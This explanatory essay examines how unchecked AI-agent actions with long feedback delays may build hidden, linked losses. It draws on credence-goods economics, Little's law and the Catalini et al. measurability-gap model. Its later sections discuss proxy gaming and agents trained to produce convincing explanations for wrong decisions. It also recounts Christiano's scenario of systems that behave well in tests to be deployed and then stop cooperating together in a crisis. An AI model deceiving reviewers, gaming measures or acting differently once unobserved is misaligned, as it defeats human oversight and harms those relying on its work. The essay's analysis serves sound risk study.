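# Systemic risk from automated actions that are cheap to take and hard to check

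## What it means for an action to be cheap to take and hard to check

An action is cheap to take and hard to check when a machine can do it for very little money, but a person needs far more money, skill or time to find out whether the machine did it right. For example, software can translate an English contract into Japanese in seconds, for a few cents. A manager who reads no Japanese has to hire a bilingual lawyer to find out whether clause 14 still means the same thing, and may well decide that one contract isn't worth the fee.

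Accepting work without checking it usually does no harm. Economists and AI safety researchers disagree about what happens when thousands of organisations do so thousands of times a day. Some expect the mistakes to accumulate unnoticed, then cause losses late and all at once. Others expect them to remain an ordinary cost of doing business. The worry is older than AI, since patients and car owners have long paid for work they could not judge. But a human translator who needed two days for a contract could produce only so many contracts to check, and software has removed that limit.

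### The terms

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions by itself over many steps, such as changing code, filing papers or moving money. If someone wants a refund on a train ticket, a chatbot can write out instructions, while an agent logs in to the railway's website, fills in the claim and submits it. Definitions of an agent vary from field to field. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, uses four criteria instead of choosing one definition: autonomy, the pursuit of complex goals, direct effects on the outside world, and generality. In practice, its requirements included that a system reliably make at least three calls to other programs on its own and have permission to change things on a computer as well as read them.

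That permission matters most here. Staufer and colleagues note that harm from chatbots often occurs when a person acts on their output, whereas an agent can cause harm directly. A person who reads a chatbot's answer before acting on it is a kind of checker, and an agent can act without one.

The deployer is the firm or public body that uses an automated system and gains from it, such as a railway that has an agent decide refund claims. The company that built the agent is a different party. The European Union's AI Act has a slightly wider definition, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. It covers anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes, and does not mention gain. The definition here includes gain because the deployer keeps the savings from automation and decides how much checking to pay for, while someone else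 may be harmed by a mistake.

Verification, or checking, means finding out whether an action achieved what people intended. A plumber who turns on the tap and sees water has run a test, but the householder also wants to know whether the joint behind the wall will hold. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026), a theory of who answers for the work of AI agents, sets a stricter standard. It defines the cost of verification as the cost of determining whether an output is correct, complete, defensible and usable, where "defensible" means that someone can stand behind it afterwards.

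A latent error is one that exists but that nobody has noticed. If a traveller misspells a surname when booking a flight in January, and the airline's desk turns the passenger away in August, the error was latent for seven months. Those seven months are the feedback delay, the time between an action and the moment when its error shows by itself. Hospital safety researchers use "latent error" differently. In *No Blame No Gain*, an article on blame in medicine, it means a flaw in the system, such as an organisational structure that leaves staff unaware that a task is theirs. The two senses overlap because people usually recognise such flaws only after the unwanted event has happened, as *Systematic risk management for a planned gas shutdown*, a German hospital paper, observes.

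A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what somebody wants. If a call centre wants satisfied customers but measures the length of calls, its staff learn to hang up quickly.

Systemic risk is the risk that failures spread or coincide and stop a whole system from working, rather than just one part. If one shop's card reader breaks, customers can go next door, but if the payment network behind all the card readers breaks, nobody in town can pay by card. This definition follows *What Is Systemic Risk* (Kaufman and Scott, 2003), which is about banks and treats most or all of the parts moving together as evidence of systemic risk. The AI Act uses the phrase more narrowly, for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the sense used here, even a very ordinary program can create systemic risk, while a very expensive mistake does not if its effects stay within one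 part of the system.

### Why checking is hard

Sometimes checking is hard because it needs an expert and experts are scarce, as with the contract. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models a world in which AI can do most measurable work, and treats the capacity to check as hours multiplied by experience. An hour from a veteran therefore provides much more checking capacity than an hour from a novice. A firm can't quickly make up the difference by hiring more novices, because people gain experience by doing the work over years. Veterans also charge more, and if their pay rises faster than their speed, expert checking gets more expensive even as it gets quicker. Catalini and colleagues add that a manager who can judge the work of one agent may have no way to judge a hundred agents running at once.

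In other cases an expert is available, but the facts needed to check the work are not yet known. Suppose an actuary forecasts how long today's 30-year-olds will live, and a pension fund uses the forecast to set their contributions. If the forecast is three years too low, the fund will owe each of them, on average, three more years of pension than it has planned for. Most of them will still be alive in fifty years, so the actuary will have retired long before the size of the error is clear. By contrast, if a programmer leaves out a bracket, the compiler (the program that translates code into machine instructions) rejects the file within milliseconds and points to the line.

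A colleague can redo the actuary's arithmetic in an afternoon, and each year's deaths give a little early evidence, but paying more cannot reveal the outcome early. Catalini and colleagues, who use a venture capital investment as their example of a slow result, count the delay as part of the cost of checking, because whoever vouches for the result is responsible for it until the outcome is known. In their account, experience can shorten the wait, because an experienced expert can often predict how a case will end. That is plausible when the expert has seen many cases end, but much less so for fifty-year forecasts, because hardly anyone sees even one through to its end.

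Some tasks still have no test that captures what people want. Code that pays refunds to the wrong passengers can still compile. Exam marks stand in for education, and a crash-test dummy stands in for everyone who might sit in the car. Catalini and two colleagues cite research by one of them, Wu, on rules that regulators turn into specific measurements of this kind. It found that firms without strong internal alignment overwhelmingly worked towards the narrow test at the expense of its broader aim. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

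Better tests help, but only up to a point. Once someone writes a check down as a test, a machine can run it, and Catalini and colleagues then count it as one more automated task. By their definition, human checkers are left with whatever nobody has managed to measure. How much this tells us is debatable, since that remainder could be large or could shrink to very little, depending on the task.

Spending more money helps with some of these difficulties but not others. Higher fees will eventually produce more bilingual lawyers, but they will not shorten the wait to see how a pension turns out or settle what a good education is. Many tasks involve all three difficulties. Judging whether a doctor chose the right treatment for a slow disease takes another doctor, several years, and a view about what the patient cared about.

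### Credence goods

Economists named part of this problem long before AI agents existed. In 1970 Phillip Nelson sorted goods by how buyers learn their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) illustrates his classes with petrol, whose properties everybody knows; clothes, which buyers inspect before paying; and wine, which they judge by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added goods whose quality buyers cannot judge even after use, and called them credence goods because buyers have to take them on trust.

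Repairs are the standard example. A car breaks down, the garage charges for a new engine, and the car runs again. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) explains that the owner can see that the problem is gone but cannot tell whether a small adjustment would have fixed it. The garage may have replaced the engine unnecessarily. It may also have made only the adjustment and charged for an engine, which is why people advise car owners to ask for the old part back. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) attributes the trouble to the seller knowing more than the buyer about what the buyer needs, combined with the lower cost of having the same seller make the diagnosis and do the work.

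Evidence suggests that sellers use this advantage. Chiu and Karni cite a study of the Swiss canton of Ticino, where the general population had a third more operations than doctors and their relatives. Doctors may differ from other people in health and habits, so that figure alone proves little. Chiu and Karni also cite stronger evidence from a field experiment with taxis in Athens, where drivers took passengers who seemed not to know the best route on significantly longer detours.

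Markets can solve this problem on their own under some conditions but not others. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that posted prices can be enough to keep experts honest if three conditions hold. First, customers must be alike. Second, diagnosis and repair must be so much cheaper together that customers have both done by the same expert. Third, either customers must be able to verify what work the expert did, or a liability rule must protect them against inadequate work. Chiu and Karni drop the first two conditions by letting customers go to another expert and differ in their patience and in what a second opinion costs them, and find that no equilibrium in their model is free of fraud.

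Both results assume that the buyer learns something soon after paying. In Chiu and Karni's market, the customer refuses to pay unless the repair works, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer report that every earlier model of credence goods assumed either that the work was visible or that the seller was liable for a visible result. The buyer of the pension forecast gets no such early feedback. In that sense the classic credence good is the easier case, and a remedy that works for garages may not work for actions with long feedback delays.

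*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), an experimental study of AI in these markets, points out that consumers can use language models, the systems behind chatbots, to evaluate what a possibly self-interested expert tells them. They can also use the model in place of the expert, but then they can't adequately evaluate the model's knowledge either. An AI agent can leave its user in the same position as a car owner sold an unnecessary engine, even without the mechanic's financial motive, if it makes a mistake the user can't see.

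### How unseen errors add up

The railway example can be extended with invented numbers. The railway's staff used to decide 100 refund claims a day, and reviewers checked all of them. About 2% of the decisions were wrong, so the reviewers found and corrected about two errors a day. Now an agent decides 1,000 claims a day with the same error rate. The reviewers can still check only 100 a day, which they pick at random, and they catch every error in those.

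The agent's error rate is no higher than the staff's was, but it makes 20 errors a day and the reviewers catch only two. If each of the other 18 takes 200 days to surface, perhaps when a passenger complains or an auditor goes through the books, about 18 × 200 = 3,600 errors are undiscovered at any time.

The calculation is an instance of Little's law, a result from the study of queues. Little and Graves, in *Little's Law*, introduce it with a wine lover who keeps buying bottles and storing them in a cellar. The average stock equals the rate at which things arrive multiplied by the average time they stay, so someone who buys two bottles a week and keeps each for a year has about a hundred. For errors, the stock equals the rate at which they slip through multiplied by the feedback delay. Small changes to the railway's case show how much depends on the delay:

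| Case | Wrong per day | Unseen per day | Feedback delay | Latent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 decisions, all checked | 2 | 0 | 200 days | 0 |
| 1,000 decisions, 100 checked | 20 | 18 | 200 days | 3,600 |
| The same, with half the error rate | 10 | 9 | 200 days | 1,800 |
| The same, with errors that surface quickly | 20 | 18 | 2 days | 36 |
| The same, with errors that surface after 20 years | 20 | 18 | 7,300 days | 131,400 |

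Little's law describes long-run averages, but the period before the system reaches them may be more dangerous. If every error takes exactly 200 days to surface, then on day 199 the railway has about 3,600 latent errors and no complaints. Its managers could reasonably look at that record and give the agent more to do. If they later switch the agent off, its errors will keep surfacing for another 200 days.

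If reviewers could tell which claims looked suspicious and so catch half of all errors, the stock of undetected errors would fall from 3,600 to 2,000. Even the larger stock may be worth carrying. Suppose automation saves the railway £5 per decision and a wrong refund costs it £50. The railway then saves £5,000 a day and loses £900 to undetected errors, so it comes out well ahead, although £180,000 of losses it has already incurred are missing from its accounts. If passengers bear the £50 instead, the railway has even less reason to look for errors.

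A large stock of undetected errors becomes a systemic risk only if something links the errors. If the 3,600 errors are unrelated, such as a wrong date for one passenger and a wrong fare for another, they surface at about 18 a day and the railway can budget for them. But if they all come from one misreading of the refund rules, which every other railway's agent shares, a single court ruling would expose all of them at once across the industry. Errors can also cause more errors, as when a wrong refund record is used to set next year's fares. The calculation from rate and delay is the same in all these cases, so it doesn't show whether the errors are linked.

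### Where the views divide

There are four competing views of where this leads. Catalini and colleagues argue that hidden losses will grow because of a widening "measurability gap" between the share of tasks that machines can do affordably and the share that people can check affordably. Some AI safety researchers go further and expect humans to lose control of systems that pursue proxies without effective checks. Others think that prices, liability and insurance will make deployers pay for their mistakes, and therefore for checking. A fourth group thinks that AI will make checking cheap as well. Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether people skip checks that cost more than they save, whether human checkers stay attentive and skilled, how long errors stay hidden, whether errors cause damage individually or in combination, and whether unchecked work by AI agents is already accumulating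 in software.

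## The economic case that unchecked automation builds up hidden losses

The most detailed argument that unchecked work will cause growing losses comes from Catalini and colleagues, three business-school researchers who published their model in February 2026. It was still a working paper in June, according to MIT Sloan's press release *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026). The "AGI" in the paper's title stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can work with broad autonomy across many kinds of task.

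The paper predicts that the measurability gap will widen because machine work gets cheaper as computing power grows, while checking depends on people's time and experience, which grow slowly. It models this with a few equations, and some of its most pessimistic conclusions depend on their details.

### Two costs and four zones

Imagine every task in the economy in a line, from the easiest to automate to the hardest, and give each a number i between 0 and 1. Let K stand for computing power, together with the knowledge and data that make it useful. Then

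cost to automate = i / K

If K doubles, the cost of having a machine do any task halves. Firms automate a task when this cost is below the wage they would otherwise pay.

The cost of having a person check the result is

cost to verify = wage × feedback delay / experience

Delay raises the cost of checking and experience lowers it, for the reasons given in the previous section. People check a task if this cost is below the verification budget. More computing power makes the work cheaper but not the checking, because K does not appear in the second formula.

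Comparing each cost with its limit sorts tasks into four zones. The examples are the paper's, apart from the haircut:

| Zone | Machine cheaper than the wage? | Checking within budget? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Yes | Yes | Predicting how a protein folds |
| Runaway Risk Zone | Yes | No | Running a hedge fund whose risks take years to show |
| Human Manual or Artisan Zone | No | Yes | Cutting hair |
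| Pure Tacit Zone | No | No | Choosing which very young company to back |

Nothing in the model keeps firms out of the Runaway Risk Zone. Automating saves them the wage, so it is profitable if other people bear most of the damage from mistakes.

The measurability gap is the share of tasks that can be automated for less than the wage minus the share that can be checked for less than the verification budget. The model's verified share is the proportion of automated work that people can afford to check. The paper first defines it as a share of all tasks, but uses it as a share of deployed tasks when calculating losses. The figures below also use the share of deployed tasks.

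### How unchecked work turns into losses

Alignment, in this model, is a number between 0 and 1 for how closely the agents' work serves what people intended. It changes over time according to this law:

change in alignment = (1 − alignment) × oversight time − alignment × drift sensitivity × gap

Oversight time is the share of human time spent steering and checking agents, and it raises alignment. Drift sensitivity is how quickly the agents' work moves away from its purpose when nobody corrects it. A negative gap counts as zero. The reasoning is that an agent pursues a proxy, and human correction used to keep that proxy close to the purpose. Where people lack the resources to check, that correction stops.

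The two terms balance when

alignment = oversight time / (oversight time + drift sensitivity × gap)

In the paper's model, alignment decays exponentially without oversight. If drift sensitivity is 1 and the gap is 0.7, alignment halves about once per unit of time, but the paper doesn't define that unit. Exponential decay best describes an agent that its developers keep retraining on its own scores. A finished program doesn't change just because nobody checks it, though its environment may change.

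The losses, which the paper calls a leak, are

X = (1 − alignment) × (1 − verified share) × agent labour

Catalini and colleagues call X the "Trojan Horse" externality. An externality is a harm to someone other than the person who causes it, and this one is a Trojan Horse because bad work looks like good work when it arrives. One of their examples is a tutoring program that earns high satisfaction scores by giving students the answers. Another is an automated hedge fund with smooth returns and a hidden risk of ruin, like Long-Term Capital Management, the American fund that collapsed in 1998.

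The model subtracts X, the leak, from the economy's output, leaving less for people to consume or invest even while recorded output rises. If the leak outgrows the gains in productivity, the result is what the paper calls a "Hollow Economy", where much activity is recorded but little of it is useful. An extra agent adds output through the part of its work that people check, and uses up resources through the leak. Before the economy becomes hollow, it reaches a tipping point where alignment is so low that an extra agent's leak exceeds the output it adds. Beyond that point, more deployment makes society poorer, although the firm that deploys the agent may still profit.

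### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, the wage and experience are both 1, the verification budget is 0.3, oversight time is 0.2 and drift sensitivity is 1. The feedback delay on task i equals i, so errors take longest to appear on the tasks that are hardest to automate. Agent labour equals K, and we assume that alignment has reached equilibrium.

At K = 0.5, machines can do the easiest half of the tasks for less than the wage. People can afford to check tasks with i below 0.3, so the gap is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and they check 0.3 / 0.5 = 60% of what the machines do. Alignment is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.5. The leak is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10.

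At K = 1, machines can do everything, while people can still afford to check only the first 0.3. The gap is 0.7, the verified share is 30%, and alignment drops to 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22. The leak is 0.78 × 0.7 × 1, or about 0.54.

Doubling computing power has multiplied the leak by more than five, because there is more agent labour, people check a smaller share of it, and it serves their purposes less well. The amount of checked agent work is still 0.3, which was 60% of 0.5 and is now 30% of 1.

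The example also shows how the tipping point moves. At K = 0.5, each unit of agent labour leaks 0.2 and yields 0.6 of checked work, so society gains if a unit of checked work is worth more than a third of a unit of output. At K = 1, a unit of checked work has to be worth more than 1.8 units of output.

Beyond K = 1, there is nothing left to automate. The gap and alignment stay constant, while the leak grows in proportion to agent labour, reaching about 1.09 at K = 2.

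### Two forces against the checkers

So far people's experience has stayed constant, but the paper predicts that it will fall through a "missing junior loop". Experience grows with the time people spend on ordinary work and deliberate practice, and fades at a steady rate. A trainee auditor learns to recognize a forged invoice partly by reviewing thousands of genuine ones. If software reviews them instead, the trainee never gains the expertise needed to check the software.

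In the equations, experience settles at practice time divided by the rate of fading, so a fifth less practice eventually means a fifth less experience. If experience falls from 1 to 0.8 in the example with K = 1, people can afford to check only tasks with i below 0.24. The gap becomes 0.76 and the leak rises from about 0.54 to about 0.60, a small increase compared with the one caused by the extra computing power.

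The fall would also be slow. If experience fades by 10% a year, half the fall takes about seven years. The delay is even longer in a related model from *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026), a study of which jobs consist of doing work and which of judging it. In that model, the number of senior evaluators doesn't fall until the first smaller class of trainees would have become senior. Gan calls that prediction untested, and the evidence on junior hiring is disputed.

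The other force is the "codifier's curse". When a radiologist corrects an AI system's reading of a scan, the correction becomes an example the next version can learn from. With enough corrections, the hospital needs fewer radiologists. Catalini and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma. Radiologists as a group might gain by refusing to supply the data, but few of them know anything that no colleague knows, so if one turns down the fee for supplying it, another will accept.

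The curse widens the range of tasks that machines can do cheaply. It doesn't directly reduce what people can check, and the paper leaves the curse out of its core equations to keep them simple. The same corrections may also help the people who check the machines' work. The paper proposes archives of failures, near misses and eventual outcomes to help people recognise errors sooner, and a radiologist's corrections belong in such an archive as much as in a training set. The paper doesn't work out which effect is larger, so it leaves open whether expert corrections widen or narrow the gap between what machines can do cheaply and what people can check.

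### Three ways to restore the balance

The paper's first remedy is observability, meaning tools that condense agents' actions into signals an expert can read quickly. In the model, these tools shorten the feedback delay. In the Farsight interview *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini compared them to a pilot's cockpit, which summarises a complicated machine and draws attention to anything unusual.

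"Accelerated mastery" would rebuild experience by giving people simulated practice in place of the junior work they no longer do. An auditor, for example, might train on invented accounts with frauds planted in them. But according to the paper, if a simulator can reproduce a task perfectly, a machine can also learn the task from it, so simulated practice can bring people up to the frontier of knowledge but not past it.

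"Graceful degradation" reduces the damage from the gap without narrowing it. For instance, an agent that can't confirm a supplier's new bank details would hold the payment instead of guessing. In the model, this lowers drift sensitivity.

The table applies changes of this kind to the example. Each row after the second differs from the K = 1 case in one way.

| Case | Gap | Verified share | Alignment | Leak |
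|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 0.5 | 0.20 | 60% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| K = 1 | 0.70 | 30% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Experience falls to 0.8 | 0.76 | 24% | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Feedback delays halve, or experience doubles | 0.40 | 60% | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Drift sensitivity halves, or oversight time doubles | 0.70 | 30% | 0.36 | 0.45 |

In this example, shortening delays helps more than making agents safer, because it raises both alignment and the verified share. The ranking could change with other starting numbers. Doubling the verification budget would have the same effect as halving the delays, which is why the paper also recommends liability rules that make deployers pay for failures.

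### What the conclusions depend on

The model counts agent work as productive only if people can check it. At K = 1 in the example, 0.3 units of agent labour are checked work and 0.54 are leak. The remaining 0.16 units did what people wanted without anyone confirming it, and the model counts them neither as output nor as loss. The results can be odd. At the railway in the previous section, reviewers left 900 refund decisions a day unchecked, and 882 of those were right. The model would count none of the 882 as output, even though the passengers got the correct refund.

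The rule makes more sense for a bridge design, which nobody can use until an engineer has certified it. But for refunds and most office work, it overstates the losses from not checking, so it puts the tipping point too close.

A larger problem is that the paper's equations don't model the delayed losses it describes. The paper says hidden debt piles up and then comes due in a sudden shock. Catalini likewise spoke of "technical debt accumulating behind the scenes" in Murray's MIT Sloan article, *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*. But the equations subtract the leak from output as it occurs, as a steady drain. They include no stock of hidden losses and no mechanism that would make losses surface together.

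Little's law gives the missing stock, as it did for the railway, by multiplying the leak by the average delay before errors appear. At K = 0.5, the unchecked tasks in the example have an average delay of 0.4, so the hidden stock is 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.04. At K = 1, the average delay is 0.65 and the stock is about 0.35. The stock grows almost ninefold while the leak grows about fivefold, because errors in the last tasks to be automated also take the longest to appear. This supports the claim that losses accumulate out of sight. The sudden collapse requires a further assumption, that the errors are linked. The paper argues for this by citing precedents such as the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share trading seized up within minutes, but it doesn't fit the model to any of them.

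The model also values the leak arbitrarily. It measures X in units of agent labour and subtracts it from output one for one, as if every misdirected hour destroyed the same amount. But a wrong drug dose can do far more harm than a wrong refund, even if both take an agent equally long.

The model also assumes that computing power, K, does not affect the cost to verify. This assumption is much of the reason that the gap is, as Catalini and colleagues write, "structurally destined to widen". Suppose instead that more computing power shortened feedback delays, perhaps through better simulation, so that the delay on task i was i / K. The gap would still reach 0.7 at K = 1, but by then machines would be doing everything, and any further computing power would help only the checkers. The gap would shrink to 0.4 at K = 2 and close at about K = 3.3. This would not help with the pension forecast, because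 checking it means waiting for people to die. For a bridge or a piece of software, a good simulation might reveal in an hour a fault that would otherwise take years to appear. The gap could therefore close in some fields and widen in others.

In the paper's core equations, checking one task costs the same whether ten tasks are waiting or ten million. The paper says that agent labour will outrun human oversight and force the verified share to zero, but in its example the share stays at 30% however large K becomes, unless experience falls or checkers' pay rises.

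Gan has a formula that does include volume:

checked share = machine-checkable share + (1 − machine-checkable share) × human capacity / human workload

If machines can check 20% of the work and people have time for half of the rest, the checked share is 20% + 80% × 0.5 = 60%. If the volume doubles and people have no more time, the share falls to 40%. It cannot fall below 20%, because the mechanical checks grow with the volume. This calculation is a better description of an overwhelmed review team, and its result is less extreme than the one in the paper's prose.

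*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models how much human effort AI-assisted work requires. In this model, too, checking time grows in proportion to output. An agent that reliably checked itself could bring the time people spend checking each unit close to zero. But people would first need experience with the agent's work to know they could trust it, and in the model the experience they need grows with the size of the task.

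Two parts of the paper's account of expertise conflict. The missing junior loop makes checking more expensive as experience falls, but if veterans' pay rises faster than their speed, checking gets more expensive as experience rises. Suppose that a checker's pay equals experience squared while ordinary wages stay at 1. When experience falls from 1 to 0.8, people can afford to check 37.5% of tasks instead of 30%, and the leak drops from 0.54 to 0.47, so losing expertise helps in this example. Both ideas can hold if pay depends on how rare experience is, because a general loss of experience would then raise the remaining experts' pay. However, the equations don't separate the level of experience from its rarity.

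The gap can also mislead because it compares two totals that may not cover the same tasks. Suppose the tasks easiest to automate were the slowest to reveal their errors, with a delay of 1 − i. This is plausible, since a spreadsheet can produce a fifty-year pension forecast in a second. At K = 0.3, machines would do the 30% of tasks that are easiest to automate, and people could check only the hardest 30%. Nobody would check any machine work, yet the gap would be 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, so alignment would settle at 1 and the leak at zero. Catalini and colleagues recognise that the danger lies in tasks that machines do and people can't check. They use the gap as a proxy for the share of such tasks because they expect the two to grow together.

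The paper treats using AI to check AI as a trap. These checks get cheaper as K grows, so firms will want to use them, but a checker with the same design and training as the agent may miss the same errors. The model represents this by multiplying drift sensitivity by a penalty "much greater than one", which the paper does not estimate. The formula also has a flaw. The penalty multiplies the gap, so it has no effect if cheap AI checks bring every task within budget and reduce the gap to zero. Alignment would then improve, which is the opposite of what the paper predicts.

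The trap reappears if only human checks count towards closing the gap. With a penalty of 10 and K = 1, alignment falls from 0.22 to 0.03 and the leak rises from 0.54 to 0.68. Experiments are needed to measure how often AI checkers share an agent's blind spots.

The paper's model uses no data, so it has no measured values for drift sensitivity, the verification budget or the rate at which experience fades. It can show whether the leak grows or shrinks when one of these changes, but not whether the leak in a real economy would be a thousandth of output or half of it.

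### Critics and Catalini's answers

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, discussed the paper in March 2026 in issue 447 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2026). He took the paper's thesis seriously and passed on several of its recommendations, but also asked whether the paper was "theory slop". Parts of it read to him like AI-generated text, especially the economic theory, which seemed to be there more for "the performance of theory" than to support the argument. He added that there was no real way to know.

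Whether an equation is right doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. But the complaint about performance has some basis, because the paper's two most alarming claims don't follow from its core equations. Those claims are that the verified share goes to zero and that the losses arrive in a sudden shock.

*Theory Slop*, a blog post that took its title from Clark's remark and was drafted with AI help, calls the paper's central idea inconsistent. It argues that nobody will need to check AI's work if AI reaches the level of judgement the paper expects. This confuses being right with being known to be right. A company with a faultless accountant still pays an auditor, because its shareholders can't see that the accountant is faultless. The objection would succeed if AI could prove its results in a form that people could easily check, and the paper accepts that this already happens with mathematical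 proofs.

The post also says that institutions already deal with the problem. Lawyers, doctors and engineers sign off work under a licence, so they have little reason to pass on unchecked AI output when doing so could end their careers. Catalini and colleagues partly agree. They expect firms to pay for expert checkers where failure is expensive for the firm itself, as in healthcare, finance and defence, but to skip the checks where the harm is spread thinly over other people. The disagreement is therefore about how much work falls outside the licensed professions and their liabilities. Another possible restraint is market prices, which discourage AI agents from pursuing proxies in a model from Pinter (2026), *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*.

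A third complaint, that the paper should have credited the economist Michael Kremer, is mistaken. According to the post, the model's main mechanism is an idea Kremer published in 1993, that one failed check destroys the value of the whole output. The paper does call verification the "ultimate weak link", but its equations add checked agent work to human work, and a failure removes only its own share of the output.

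Catalini hasn't answered these critics point by point, but the interviewer for Farsight raised some related doubts with him. One was that tools for helping checkers would themselves need checking. He agreed that new layers of technology bring new risks, but said that the tools should condense information instead of adding to it, that firms should keep records of failures and near misses, and that regulation should make deployers bear the cost of the risks. That would reduce the burden, though somebody would still have to check whether the condensed version leaves out anything important.

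The interviewer also asked whether the model describes only software. Catalini replied that software comes first because it has the fastest feedback and the most automated tests, and that legal due diligence, financial modelling and medical triage will follow as AI makes more kinds of work measurable. That may be true, but making legal work measurable enough to automate may also make some of its errors easier to detect, which would weaken the argument that losses stay hidden.

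His first policy priority was retraining, followed by support for open-source AI models, public stores of reliable data that would let insurers price risk, and better conditions for start-ups. He opposed comprehensive European-style regulation because he thought the technology changes faster than laws do.

The paper says that AI will transform the global economy within 12 to 24 months. When the interviewer asked whether existing models were good enough for that, Catalini said yes, and that the full effects haven't appeared yet because checking is the "final bottleneck". This fits poorly with the rest of his argument, because hidden losses build up only where firms go ahead without checking. Firms that hold work back until someone has checked it lose speed, but they let few errors through.

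## The AI safety case that unchecked optimisation ends in loss of control

In the economic model, unchecked agents waste part of what they produce. Some AI safety researchers expect a worse outcome, in which people can no longer correct automated systems and so lose their say over how society develops. Paul Christiano, who studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, gave an early and influential statement of this view in *What failure looks like* (2019). He describes a gradual failure and doubts that one malicious machine will suddenly take over.

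### Getting what you measure

Christiano starts from the claim that machine learning, which can search through a huge number of strategies, widens the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. For example, a campaign that wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try a thousand messages and keep whichever works. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether Alice would be good for the country, because no quick result shows whether the campaign has succeeded. Similarly, police can count reported crimes more easily than actual crimes.

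Christiano expects proxies to work at first and later to stop matching their purpose. A police force that wants fewer complaints can either prevent crime or discourage people from complaining, and a wide enough search will find the second method too. For a while, people notice such tricks and improve the measure. As the systems get more complex, improving the measure becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people hand that work to machines, which again pursue something measurable. He thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because appearing prosperous is one of the easily measured goals.

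### Why an incomplete measure can do harm

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. That could happen without anybody being worse off, so we can't tell from the law how much damage to expect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when pursuing an incomplete measure leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing.

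Their example is a website that recommends content. Its owners care about four things, but two are enough to show the mechanism. Let a be advertising revenue, which the site measures, and b the well-being of its users, which it does not. The total value is a + b. Users have limited attention, so a² + b² cannot exceed 100, and neither number can fall below zero. A program then raises a as far as it will go:

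| Stage | Revenue (measured) | Well-being (unmeasured) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| Early | 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| Best point | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| Late | 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| End | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

The first step is a good trade because it adds 3.2 units of revenue and removes only 1.6 units of well-being. The last step adds 0.4 units of revenue and removes 2.8 units of well-being. Revenue rises in every row, so an owner who looks only at revenue sees steady success.

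Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be as large as you like, whichever goods the measure includes and however the program searches, under two conditions. First, increasing any good far enough must eventually become impossible or require giving up more than the increase is worth. Second, at least one unmeasured good must be able to fall very far. In the table, well-being can't fall below zero, which limits the damage. A site that began with a = 1 and b = 3 would end up better off, with a total of 10 instead of 4. How alarming the theorem is therefore depends on how bad the unmeasured thing can get. It can get worse when a country's courts stop working than when a website makes its users unhappy, because a country is harder to leave.

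People can also change the measure as they go. In the model, this reliably helps if the program never wastes resources, if people keep the measure focused on whatever matters most to them at the time, and if the program changes the world slowly compared with the time they take to react. An owner who reviews the site at every row of the table can stop at the best point, but would miss it by waiting until the last row for a first review. However, the model assumes that people see the true state of the world at each review, so the guarantee does not cover cases where checking is hard.

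A measure can also fail without leaving anything out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a small reward for a step towards a goal can stop an agent from ever reaching the goal. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an agent gets 100 points for finishing a job and then has to wait 1,000 turns before starting another, an average of about 0.1 points a turn. If it also gets 5 points for each turn it spends preparing, it scores best by preparing forever.

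### Mistakes that survive because they look right

In the economic model, losses come from work that nobody checks. Christiano's argument implies that some losses will also come from work that people have checked and approved, because training reinforces whatever the checker likes.

The railway example from the first section shows the difference. The railway's agent decides 1,000 refund claims a day and gets 20 wrong. Suppose reviewers can recognise only ten of these mistakes, because the other ten come with convincing explanations. Reviewers find about one mistake in a random sample of 100 decisions, so managers estimate that there are ten a day. The developers then retrain the agent on the reviewers' verdicts. If the agent learns the refund rules better, the ten obvious mistakes disappear and the ten convincing ones remain. If it learns to write better explanations instead, all 20 remain.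 In both cases, reviewers find no mistakes in their samples.

Paying reviewers to read all 1,000 decisions would not help, since they would approve those mistakes as well. The railway would need a different kind of check, or it would have to wait for passengers to complain. The mistakes may also all be in the same direction. An agent that learns from passengers' ratings will tend to pay too much, so its errors add up, whereas random errors would partly cancel out. Still, in the first case retraining halved the number of errors. Selecting for decisions that look right helps whenever being right is the easiest way to look right, but Christiano doesn't estimate how often that happens.

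In the second half of his post, Christiano extends this reasoning to systems that seek influence for its own sake, which training might produce. Such a system would do well in tests in order to be deployed, and stricter tests for good behaviour would favour systems that are better at seeming well behaved. These systems would be useful most of the time, but during a war or a large cyberattack many of them might stop cooperating at once, when people could no longer recover. Christiano writes that he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. He also points out that people who fix every small problem promptly may never see a medium-sized failure that warns them of a larger one.

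### Institutions that stop needing people

In Christiano's scenario, AI systems pursue the wrong goals. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if every system does what its owner asked.

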